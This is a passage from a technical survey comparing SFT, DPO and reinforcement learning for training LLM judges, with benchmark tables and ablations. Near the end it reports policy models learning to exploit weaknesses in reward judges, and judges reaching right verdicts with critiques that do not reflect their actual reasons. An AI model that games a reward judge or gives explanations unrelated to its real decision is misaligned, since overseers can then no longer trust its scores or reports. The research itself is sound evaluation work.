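| DeCert | Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3, one order | 63.9% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| | | HelpSteer3, both orders | 45.2% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| DeCert | Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3, one order | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| | | HelpSteer3, both orders | 53.6% | 53.8% | 62.9% |

### SFR-Judge: a large gain on pairs, a small one on ratings

How much DPO helped SFR-Judge depended on the evaluation protocol. SFT alone produced 0.11 of the 0.13 improvement in rating correlation, but only 1.9 of the 9.6 points gained on pairwise benchmarks and 0.4 of the 3.0 points on binary ones. One possible reason is that a judge can learn to apply a five-point rubric largely by imitating good examples, while comparing two responses requires it to find the difference that matters.

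Much of the pairwise gain came from the verdict-only pairs. Without them, the judge's lead over SFT fell from 7.7 points to 3.1 on pairwise benchmarks and from 2.6 to 1.5 on binary ones.

This makes the comparison with SFT harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues do not report the SFT-only judge's learning rate, how many examples it saw, or whether it also saw verdict-only examples. If it trained only on long critiques, part of the 7.7-point lead comes from the training data rather than from DPO.

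The response deduction pairs, in which the judge reconstructs a response from a critique of it, mattered much less. Leaving them out lowered pairwise accuracy from 80.9% to 80.3% and binary accuracy from 85.4% to 84.8%, and raised the rating correlation from 0.68 to 0.70. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

### Con-J: learning from its own judgements

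Con-J comes closest to comparing SFT and DPO on identical data. Ye and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write judgements, then trained one version with SFT on only the correct ones and another with DPO on correct judgements paired with wrong ones. SFT improved on the untrained model by 1.0 point on text creation, 0.8 on mathematics and 1.8 on code, while DPO improved on it by 18.8, 21.6 and 8.4 points respectively.

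Even without the hinted prompts, the DPO version beat SFT by 6.7 points on text creation, 13.2 on mathematics and 4.7 on code.

A short calculation suggests why SFT did so little here. Suppose the untrained model $\pi_0$ gives the right verdict on input $x$ with probability $p$. If it wrote only its correct judgements, in the same proportions as before, each would become more probable by a factor of $1/p$:

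$$\pi_0(y \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{p}$$

The SFT loss on an average correct judgement would then fall by $\log(1/p)$. The untrained model is 63.4% accurate in mathematics, so a new model that was never wrong would lower this loss by only 0.46 nats. For a critique of 150 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token, that is about 0.6% of the total. The model can lower its training loss by more than this by memorizing the wording of particular examples, which does not help it judge new pairs.

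The calculation treats all questions as equally hard and ignores the sampling settings, so it is only a rough guide. SFT on a model's own judgements can still help. In the Self-Taught Evaluators experiment, one round of it clearly improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct, even when the model had written both the responses and the judgements.

### RISE-Judge: two stages with different questions

RISE-Judge was trained first with SFT on GPT-4o's judgements, then with DPO on its own. Its developers asked GPT-4o to judge each pair of responses in both orders. When GPT-4o was right both times, they used its judgements for SFT, along with some ordinary chat data. For the other pairs, they had the SFT-trained judge write six judgements and formed DPO pairs from the right and wrong ones. Each stage had about 20,000 examples.

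The judge trained with SFT alone scored 87.7% on RewardBench, and the one trained with both SFT and DPO scored 92.7%. The judge trained with DPO alone scored 91.8%, so most of the improvement seems to come from DPO.

But the versions differed in their starting models as well as their loss. The SFT-only judge started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has had no instruction training. The DPO-only judge started from the instruction-tuned version, which scored 87.0% without any judge training. The 0.7-point difference therefore understates the effect of SFT, which used 20,000 examples to bring a base model up to the level of an instruction-tuned one.

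The SFT-only judge was also trained on only the easier half of the two-stage judge's examples. The questions that GPT-4o failed on appeared only in the DPO stage. The five-point gain therefore reflects both a new loss and new, harder questions, and the experiment did not test SFT on those questions.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* reports that the score rose with more SFT examples and more DPO pairs, but changed little when the developers increased the number of pairs from 20,000 to 40,000.

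### DeCert: fewer reversals when the order changes

The most recent comparison comes from DeCert (Sun et al., 2026), which trained both of its models with SFT on about 10,000 judgements and then with DPO on about 8,000 pairs.

For both models, DPO raised accuracy in the original order by about three points over SFT. The gain was larger, 5.9 points for Llama and 9.1 for Qwen, when a pair counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. DPO also raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the order was swapped, from 67.6% to 74.2% for Llama and from 68.5% to 81.4% for Qwen.

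After SFT, Qwen was right on 68.5% of pairs in the original order but on only 53.8% in both orders, so on 14.7% of pairs it was no longer right once the responses were swapped. After DPO, this share fell to 8.6%. A large part of DPO's benefit was therefore greater consistency on pairs that the judge could already get right in one order. The gains in accuracy over both orders are too large to be noise from a test set of 2,000 pairs.

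SFT raised Llama's accuracy in both orders by 8.9 points but Qwen's by only 0.2. Another model had written every judgement Llama trained on, while Qwen3-8B had written five of the eight candidates for each input. This fits the calculation above, in which a model gains little from imitating text it would have written anyway. But other explanations are possible, because Qwen started from a higher score and Sun and colleagues selected the best-argued judgements.

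Some of the DPO pairs also compared a well-argued correct judgement with a badly argued one, which provided information that the SFT examples lacked. This extra supervision may explain part of the gain from the second stage.

### DPO without an SFT term

An early vendor test suggests that the SFT term in the combined loss helps. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) describes the test, which was run by Atla, the company that later released Selene Mini. Atla trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same two datasets, using SFT, DPO and a combined loss. The average correlation with reference ratings was 0.43 for SFT, 0.43 for DPO and 0.49 for the combined loss.

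Andrei calls the combined method RPO, for relative preference optimization, and describes it as learning from unpaired examples as well as pairs. In effect, though, the loss adds SFT to DPO, as SFR-Judge's does. RPO scored highest on RewardBench, with 82.0%. Plain DPO scored highest on the pairwise test PreferenceCollection, with 98.9%.

The same test showed the likelihood problem that Pang and colleagues had seen in mathematics. SFT made both correct and incorrect judgements more probable, while the combined loss made correct judgements more probable and incorrect ones less probable. This is direct evidence that training a judge by imitation alone can fail to separate good judgements from bad ones.

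However, Atla's test does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of its settings, and Con-J did well with almost no SFT term.

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) uses DPO differently. It trains on chosen and rejected answers to users' prompts rather than on judgements, on the theory that a model that learns to write better answers will also recognize them. On 297 test items, gpt-oss-120b rose from 57.9% to 62.6% (14 more correct), while Qwen3-235B fell from 62.6% to 61.3% (four fewer). There was no SFT version, so the results do not show whether SFT or DPO trains a better judge.

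### How FARE made SFT work at scale

Xu and colleagues had two objections to the usual ways of getting critiques. A judge that imitates a teacher learns from text unlike its own, and the choice of teacher can strongly affect the result. Reinforcement learning avoids the teacher but takes much more computing, which makes it hard to use on millions of examples. They chose a method in between, called iterative rejection sampling SFT:

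1. Take a batch of labeled inputs that the judge has not yet trained on, with the same mixture of tasks as the full dataset.
2. Have the current judge write four judgements of each input at temperature 0.9.
3. Compare the verdicts with the label. Keep one correct judgement at random, or drop the input if all four are wrong.
4. Remove the critique from a fixed share of the kept judgements and change their instructions to ask for a verdict alone.
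5. Sort the examples so that those the judge got right four times out of four come first and those it got right only once come last.
6. Train on them with SFT, starting from the judge's current weights, and use the new judge for the next batch.

Each batch contains 50,000 inputs for FARE-8B and 250,000 for FARE-20B, so the 2.5 million inputs take about 50 rounds for the smaller judge and 10 for the larger one. Larger batches save time because they require fewer switches between generating judgements and training. Unlike Self-Taught Evaluators, FARE starts each round from the previous round's weights.

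Keeping only one correct judgement per input prevents easy inputs from dominating the training data. If the judge is right 90% of the time on one input and 25% of the time on another, sampling four judgements for each gives an average of 3.6 correct judgements for the easy input and one for the hard input. When at most one correct judgement is kept per input, the easy input almost always supplies a training example, and the hard input supplies one 68% of the time.

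Fresh samples also change what SFT does to the judge. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the current judge gives the right verdict on $x$. If it has just written a judgement $y$ and the verdict $j$ matches the label $j^\star$, the average direction of an SFT step on that judgement is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; j=j^\star\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

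So on average, the step makes the correct verdict more probable. Each example also makes its own wording more probable, but these effects cancel across many fresh samples. They cancel less completely in a small fixed set, and the equation stops holding once training has changed the judge. This may be why SFT on self-written judgements worked for FARE but barely worked for Con-J, although nobody has tested that explanation.

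The procedure has the familiar weakness of filtering by verdict. A judge that guesses at random on a pairwise input produces at least one correct verdict in four samples 94% of the time, and FARE then trains on the accompanying critique regardless of its quality. If a judge is right only 10% of the time on an input, all four verdicts are wrong 66% of the time and the input is dropped, so the hardest inputs contribute the least.

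FARE-8B also learned partly from a teacher. Qwen's developers had publicly warned that the finished Qwen3 models are hard to train further, so Xu and colleagues started with the base version and first gave it one round of SFT on filtered judgements from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. FARE-20B started directly from gpt-oss-20B.

### What FARE's ablations found

Xu and colleagues varied several parts of the training recipe and measured average performance on five pairwise benchmarks and on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find errors in mathematical solutions.

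| Change | Pairwise | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, easy examples first | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| 8B, random order | 61.5 | 53.4 |
| 20B, hidden reasoning kept in verdict-only examples | 67.8 | 81.6 |
| 20B, hidden reasoning removed | 69.8 | 82.6 |

The order of examples barely affected pairwise judging but considerably affected error finding. The last two rows concern a problem specific to gpt-oss, which normally writes private reasoning before its visible answer. Removing that reasoning from the verdict-only examples made them less like the model's earlier training but concentrated the loss on the verdict, and both scores improved.

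The best share of verdict-only examples was less clear. For shares between 30% and 70%, the average of the two scores ranged from 56.7 to 59.6 for FARE-8B and from 76.7 to 78.5 for FARE-20B, with no steady trend. The developers chose 40% for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B. FARE-8B did just as well at 70% as at 40%, so the exact share probably matters little within that range.

Verdict-only training also worked better than expected for the smaller judge. When FARE-8B answered without a critique, its average on the pairwise benchmarks rose from 66.0 to 69.2. FARE-20B's pairwise average barely changed when it skipped both its critique and its private reasoning, but its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3.

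The whole procedure improved the starting models. On four pairwise benchmarks, the average score rose from 56.9 to 62.4 for the smaller judge and from 67.9 to 71.6 for the larger one. These averages omit a fifth benchmark, When2Call, because FARE's training data included preference pairs from the same source. Position consistency also rose, from 72.6% to 82.3% for the smaller judge and from 77.8% to 82.9% for the larger one, so methods other than DPO can also make verdicts less dependent on order.

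The smaller judge, FARE-8B, shows more modest gains when compared with the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had Qwen's full post-training but no judge training. FARE-8B scored higher on JudgeBench and three other tests, but slightly lower on PPE Correctness (63.8% against 64.8%) and RM-Bench (79.2% against 79.9%). Some of its improvement from training only made up for starting from a weaker model than Qwen3-8B.

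### How fair are the comparisons?

FARE had no DPO version, so its results do not show that repeated SFT is better than DPO. In the other experiments, SFT often had less data or a different starting point:

| Experiment | Who wrote the SFT judgements | Training in the two versions | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Amount of SFT data not given | Mostly new benchmarks |
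| Con-J | The judge itself | Correct judgements alone, or correct and wrong ones | Held out from the same collection |
| RISE-Judge | GPT-4o | SFT on 20,000 examples, or SFT plus DPO on 20,000 harder ones | RewardBench |
| DeCert | GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B | SFT on 10,000 examples, or the same plus 8,000 DPO pairs | Held out from the same collection |
| Atla | Not given | The same two datasets for each method | Familiar and new benchmarks |

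RISE-Judge and DeCert lack a control that replaces the DPO stage with more SFT on the chosen judgements from the same pairs, so some of the improvement might come from longer training. DeCert ran one pass of SFT, then three passes of DPO over that stage's data. Con-J comes closer to a controlled comparison, but it tests SFT on one fixed set of the model's own judgements, from which the model has the least to learn by imitation.

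The choice of learning rates also makes the comparison uncertain. RISE-Judge used $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. DeCert, which trained a small set of added weights instead of the full model, used $2\times10^{-4}$ for SFT and $2\times10^{-6}$ for DPO. DPO usually needs a lower rate than SFT, so the gap is expected. But none of these papers reports a search for the best rate for each method, and a badly chosen rate could make either method look worse. FARE's SFT used a constant $10^{-6}$, equal to RISE-Judge's DPO rate and one-twentieth of its SFT rate.

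The evidence on how SFT and DPO compare on data unlike the training data is weaker than the main table suggests. Con-J and DeCert compared them only on data from the same collections used for training. SFR-Judge used more varied benchmarks, but two came from the same family as its Prometheus training data. In Atla's test on BiGGen Bench, which was unlike the training data, the model trained with the combined loss scored slightly below untrained Llama but above the SFT model.

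An earlier Atla experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model also gives evidence against using SFT alone. After SFT, the judge did better than its starting model on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. In blind comparisons, Atla's staff preferred the starting model's critiques on five of six tasks. Andrei reports that the trained judge's critiques closely resembled its training examples. The experiment had no DPO judge of the same size for comparison, so it shows a danger of SFT but doesn't show that DPO avoids it.

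Comparing finished judges does not show whether SFT or DPO is better, because their ranking changes with the benchmark. RISE-Judge-32B scored 92.7% on RewardBench, while CompassJudger-1-32B, a judge trained with SFT, scored 85.2%. On JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues report 46.9% for RISE-Judge-32B and 54.6% for CompassJudger-1-32B. Differences in data probably affect these scores as much as the loss does.

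The same applies to the two Salesforce judges. FARE-8B's ratings correlate with human ones at 0.61 on FLASK and 0.62 on BiGGen Bench, compared with 0.52 and 0.59 for SFR-Judge-8B. FARE-8B also has a newer base model and more training data, so its higher correlations don't establish that SFT is the better method for ratings. Still, a judge can reach these correlations without DPO, even when ratings are the smallest part of its training data.

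The strongest evidence that DPO improves on SFT alone is for pairwise judging, when the judge is trained on a fixed set of judgements. Adding DPO to SFT helped whether those judgements came from a teacher, the judge itself or a mixture of the two, and it helped Llama and Qwen models of several sizes. DeCert's 3-point gain in one-order accuracy is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than Con-J's 21-point gain, because Con-J's SFT version learned almost nothing. For ratings, SFR-Judge gained only 0.02 from DPO, and in Atla's test DPO alone did no better than SFT. For binary judgements, the evidence for DPO is SFR-Judge's 2.6-point gain.

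A developer with one fixed set of right and wrong pairwise judgements therefore has good reason to use both SFT and DPO. If the judge can write new judgements after every round, SFT alone is a serious alternative, and each training step takes less compute because it needs no rejected output or reference model.

The missing comparison would also take fairly little extra work with FARE's procedure, which already produces wrong judgements and discards them. If the judge is right 75% of the time on an input, four samples will include both right and wrong verdicts 68% of the time, and each such input could supply a DPO pair as well as an SFT example. Training two judges from the same starting point, one with the rejected judgements and one without, would show whether DPO still helps when new examples are generated in every round.

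## What does reinforcement learning add?

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgements throughout training, usually under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whereas SFT and DPO usually train it on judgements written before training starts.

### How GRPO trains a judge

For each labeled input, the judge writes a group of judgements. A program compares each verdict with the label and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The advantage of a judgement is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

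$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the judge writes four judgements of the earlier prism question, in which Response A correctly gives 6 decimeters and Response B gives 5:

| Judgement | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 96 / 16 = 6 and finds B's error | A | 1 | +0.58 |
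| Checks both answers by multiplying back | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| Prefers A because it is longer | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| Prefers B because it is brief | B | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes the three judgements with positive advantages more probable and the last one less probable. If only one judgement had reached the right verdict, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so the rarer outcome always has the stronger effect.

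This reward, like filtering by verdict, gives full credit to the judgement that prefers A for its length, so some developers also reward the quality of the critique.

Every token in a judgement shares its advantage. With $\rho_{i,t}$ as a token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote it, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

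Here $G$ is the number of judgements in the group. The clip function limits how much the judge can change in response to one batch. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the limits are 0.8 and 1.3, so making a token in a good judgement more probable stops increasing the objective once the token is 1.3 times as probable as before. The KL term penalizes distance from a frozen reference model, and some developers set its weight $\beta$ to 0.

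DPO can also learn from right and wrong judgements, but its pairs normally stay fixed while the judge changes. Late in training, the rejected judgements may contain mistakes the judge no longer makes, and they don't include its new mistakes. GRPO always learns from the judge's current mistakes. FARE's repeated SFT also uses fresh judgements, but it discards the wrong ones.

*Think-J*, by Huang, He and Zhou (2026), includes both approaches. Its offline version needs a separate critic model to construct good and bad examples, while its online version needs only a rule that assigns the reward.

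Like DPO, GRPO needs both right and wrong verdicts on an input, because all the advantages are 0 when every verdict in the group gets the same reward. As the judge improves, more groups contain only right verdicts, so more of the compute goes to groups it can't learn from.

### J1 against a DPO judge

J1 (2025, published at ICLR 2026) allows a fairly direct comparison between reinforcement learning and DPO, because EvalPlanner learned from the same kind of data through two rounds of DPO. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs without human preference labels. In the 17,000 chat pairs, the losing response answers a modified instruction, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, and in the 5,000 mathematics pairs, the losing response reaches a wrong answer.

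The table gives accuracy in percent, and the JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval scores are consistent accuracy. FollowBenchEval is a set of 205 pairs about instructions with several constraints. PPE combines the checkable pairs of PPE Correctness with human votes.

| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 55.6 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 48.3 |
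| R1-distilled Llama 8B (SFT) | 58.9 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 30.5 | 40.9 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | 54.3 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 | 56.2 |
| J1 8B (GRPO) | 59.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.8 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B (SFT) | 68.6 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 67.4 |
| EvalPlanner 70B (DPO) | 67.9 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 73.2 |
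| J1 70B (GRPO) | 69.6 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 75.0 |

J1's average lead over EvalPlanner, the DPO judge, is 5.7 points at 8 billion parameters but only 1.8 at 70 billion. The larger J1's lead on JudgeBench is 12 of 350 pairs, and it scores slightly lower than EvalPlanner on RewardBench. EvalPlanner is also prompted to write an evaluation plan first, but this probably explains little of the gap, since J1 did about equally well when trained with a similar prompt.

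The R1-distilled models were trained with SFT on 800,000 reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. Those examples were not specifically about judging, so J1's lead over these models does not show that GRPO is better than SFT for training judges. J1 does outperform a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs, which scored 82.6% on RewardBench and 57.5% on PPE.

J1 adds less to a model that already reasons well. Qwen3-32B averaged 77.3% before judge training and 80.8% after. It gained ten points on PPE Correctness but judged only two more pairs correctly on JudgeBench.

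The simplest reward worked best. Penalizing wrong verdicts or adding a reward for correct formatting slightly lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score. The consistency reward described earlier raised consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0% to 45.4%.

### Rating judges trained on pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained J1 to score one response at a time from 0 to 10. Like PaTaRM, this version learns from preference pairs, but with a simpler reward: 1 if the preferred response gets the higher score. A multitask version learns to rate and to compare. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on PPE Correctness:

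| Version | Accuracy in one order | Consistent accuracy | Changed verdicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 74.6% | 65.2% | 14.5% |
| Rating | | 69.3% | 13.0% |
| Multitask, comparing | 76.8% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| Multitask, rating | | 70.6% | 10.5% |

Equal ratings count as errors here. With ties broken at random, the multitask judge's ratings would be right on about 75.9% of pairs, close to the 76.8% it gets when it compares the two responses directly.

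Averaging 32 ratings of each response raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%, while coin tosses would raise it to about 71.9%. A majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts reached 73.7%. Averaging required twice as many judgements as the vote because the judge rated each response separately.

### JudgeLRM and the need for reasoning

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with SFT on JudgeLM's training set, using GPT-4's scores as labels. The judge reasons about two answers and then scores each from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points for ranking the answers in the same order as GPT-4 and loses 1.5 for ranking them differently. It can also earn up to 1 point for scores close to GPT-4's, 0.2 for a gap between the two scores at least as wide as GPT-4's, and 1 for correct formatting.

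If GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 5, the judge earns 4.2 points for giving the same scores, 3.8 for giving 9 and 6, and −0.5 for giving 5 and 8. Removing the rewards for close scores and wide gaps lowered F1 on PandaLM's human-labeled test from 75.1 to 70.4. J1's finding that a simple reward is enough may therefore not extend to judges trained on scores. REAL also benefited from a finer reward.

On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an F1 of 59.8 before training, 68.0 after SFT and 75.1 after GRPO. On JudgeLM's own test, which GPT-4 labeled, GRPO beat SFT by only 1.7 points.

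Chen and colleagues then divided the PandaLM questions into five domains and estimated how often judging them required reasoning:

| Domain | Needs reasoning | F1, untrained | F1, SFT | F1, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Everyday tools | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
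| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

The gain from SFT tends to shrink as the need for reasoning grows, from 15.2 points in office productivity to 5.6 in entertainment. The trend is uneven, though, and with only five domains, one this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. GRPO's lead over SFT rises much more steadily with the need for reasoning, from zero to 4.5 points.

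The estimates of how much reasoning a question needs are also doubtful. They come from prompting a model for a score from 1 to 10, where 5 or more means the question needs reasoning. In one published example, a question about the equation $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$ gets a 3, and the explanation for the score wrongly gives $x = 2$ as a solution, though the only real solution is $x = 4$.

The judges also differ in when they reason. In its published example, the SFT judge gives its scores before its explanation, following JudgeLM's format, whereas the GRPO judge reasons first. GRPO's advantage on harder questions may therefore come from reasoning before the verdict, which SFT can also teach.

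### SFT, reinforcement learning or both?

In *Beyond Correctness*, De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues tested all four combinations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in August 2026. They built pairs from five biomedical datasets by introducing errors into correct answers, for example by changing a number in a clinical calculation. They trained the SFT version on about 48,000 judgements by Claude Opus 4.6 that matched the labels. For the reinforcement learning stage, they used GRPO on about 27,000 pairs, with J1's correctness reward.

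The table gives the share of correct pairwise verdicts, decided by majority vote over three runs:

| Task | Test pairs | Untrained | SFT | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the elements of a clinical trial | 187 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Clinical calculations | 839 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| MedBullets exam questions | 308 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
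| MedQA exam questions | 1,273 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| PubMedQA research questions | 500 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Average of the five tasks | | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

GRPO alone made the judge worse on every task. Adding it after SFT raised the average across tasks by two points, but this average gives the 187 extraction pairs as much weight as the 1,273 MedQA pairs. If every pair counts equally, SFT alone and SFT followed by GRPO both score about 0.79, because adding GRPO gained about as many correct verdicts on the structured tasks as it lost on MedQA.

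De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs the domain knowledge that SFT supplies first. That may be true in biomedicine, but it is not a general rule, since J1 improved the same Llama model without an SFT stage. Xu (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, also reports that a tool-using judge did as well without learning from a teacher as with it. The biomedical failure may partly reflect the training settings, which de Oliveira and colleagues took from J1 and applied to a small set of added weights. They also tried Qwen models but left them out because many of the outputs did not follow the required format.

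### Reasoning judges as a source of rewards

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Meta and Yale, March 2026) went beyond benchmark scores by using judges to train other models. The researchers trained two kinds of Qwen3 judge, using gpt-oss-120b's scores from 0 to 9 as labels. The non-reasoning judges learned through SFT to give only the score. The reasoning judges first learned through SFT to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and score (distillation), and were then trained with GRPO.

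In a pairwise version of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the trained reasoning judge matched gpt-oss-120b's verdict 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the trained non-reasoning judge. Before training, the model matched it 85.0% of the time with reasoning and 79.8% without. The gap was about five points both before and after training, so these results give no sign that GRPO widened it.

The researchers attribute GRPO's benefit mainly to better formatting. After distillation, 5% to 10% of the judge's outputs were unusable, for example because they repeated endlessly. GRPO cut this to less than 1%.

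Distillation added something that GRPO alone did not. The next table measures agreement with gpt-oss-120b's scores by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement on the scale used here:

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, distillation, then GRPO | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO alone | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, distillation, then GRPO | 89.3 |
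| Qwen3-14B, SFT on scores | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT on scores, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 |

Longer reasoning also helped. When the researchers distilled gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at its low setting, the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote 43 tokens on average and scored 79.9. At the high setting, it wrote 982 tokens and scored 89.3.

The researchers then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All the judges eventually gave very high scores to the models trained on their rewards. But when a non-reasoning judge supplied the rewards, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models rose at first and then fell. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed the fall, and neither rubrics nor a KL penalty prevented it. When a distilled reasoning judge with 4 or 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising. Reasoning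 judges trained with GRPO alone had similar results to the non-reasoning judges.

High scores from gpt-oss-120b do not show that the answers had improved, because the trained models learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges.

Agreement with the labels predicted these outcomes poorly. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less than the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge did, but gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to the models trained with the smaller judge. Developers who want a judge for training other models therefore need to test it by training models with it.

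Pairwise judges need far more compute when they provide the rewards, because GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and the judge has to compare every pair. In the researchers' experiments, training with pairwise rewards took about six times as long on the same hardware.

### Are the gains worth the cost?

Training the judge with GRPO also takes a lot of compute. In the March study, distillation took two or three passes through the data, each about 10 hours on eight A100 GPUs, for a total of about 160 to 240 GPU-hours. The best GRPO judges needed another 100 to 200 steps on 32 GPUs, or about 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. J1 used eight A100s for its smallest judge and 64 for its largest.

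GRPO is also sensitive to its settings. An extra reward for varied output, meant to encourage exploration, made J1 8B's text longer and more repetitive and lowered its average score from 61.8% to 59.3%. PaTaRM's judge collapsed under a slightly simpler reward, and the biomedical judge ended up worse than its starting model.

The case for GRPO is strongest for a small judge that has to reason about difficult pairs and has no strong teacher. J1 8B clearly beat its DPO counterpart, and its training did not require a teacher's judgements. With a good teacher, distillation may provide most of the benefit at much lower cost.

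If GRPO's main contribution is to prevent unusable outputs, rerunning the judge when it fails may solve the problem with less compute. With a failure rate of 10%, one retry would leave 1% of outputs unusable if failures are independent. They may not be, since some inputs could cause the judge to repeat itself every time, but a developer can check this in an afternoon before training with GRPO.

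## Do a judge's explanations give the reasons for its verdicts?

A judge's critique can mislead because its claims are false or trivial, or because they are true and important but did not influence the verdict. For example, a judge might choose Response A because it is longer, then correctly describe an arithmetic error in Response B. Most research concerns false or trivial claims, because people and models can check a critique against the responses but cannot tell from its text how the judge reached its verdict.

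### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Filtering by verdict and the usual GRPO reward both accept a lucky guess, which matches a pairwise label half the time. Suppose a judge is always right when its critique is sound and guesses when it is not. If its critiques are sound on 60% of pairs, it is right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of those right verdicts come with an unsound critique. For a judge like this with accuracy $a$, the share of right verdicts with an unsound critique is

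$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right verdicts come with unsound reasons on HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one. Among right verdicts, the critique failed this comparison 26% of the time for Gemini itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a trained reasoning judge. Gemini's accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 82%, and at that accuracy the guessing model predicts a failure rate of 22% among right verdicts. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

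These shares are approximate because a critique can make a valid point that the annotator left out, and even the best version of the comparison misjudged three of 49 hand-labeled critiques. When Gemini was asked whether a critique was correct without being shown the human one, it made 13 errors out of 49.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, reach the same correct verdict for different reasons. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. A human expert preferred Response B because Response A broke the limit and never named the product. The larger model, o3, found both faults, but o3-mini credited Response B for its emoji and for a heading that promised ads under 100 characters, without checking the length of either response.

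### Con-J's critiques during training

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade critiques from five checkpoints of Con-J, trained on 2,000 to 50,000 pairs of judgements. As training went on, the critiques became more correct but agreed less with the verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the critiques because the training labels concern only the verdicts.

On the three-point agreement scale, a critique gets 3 if its reasons support the verdict, 2 if they favor neither side, and 1 if they contradict it. A falling average could therefore mean more neutral critiques, more contradictory ones, or both.

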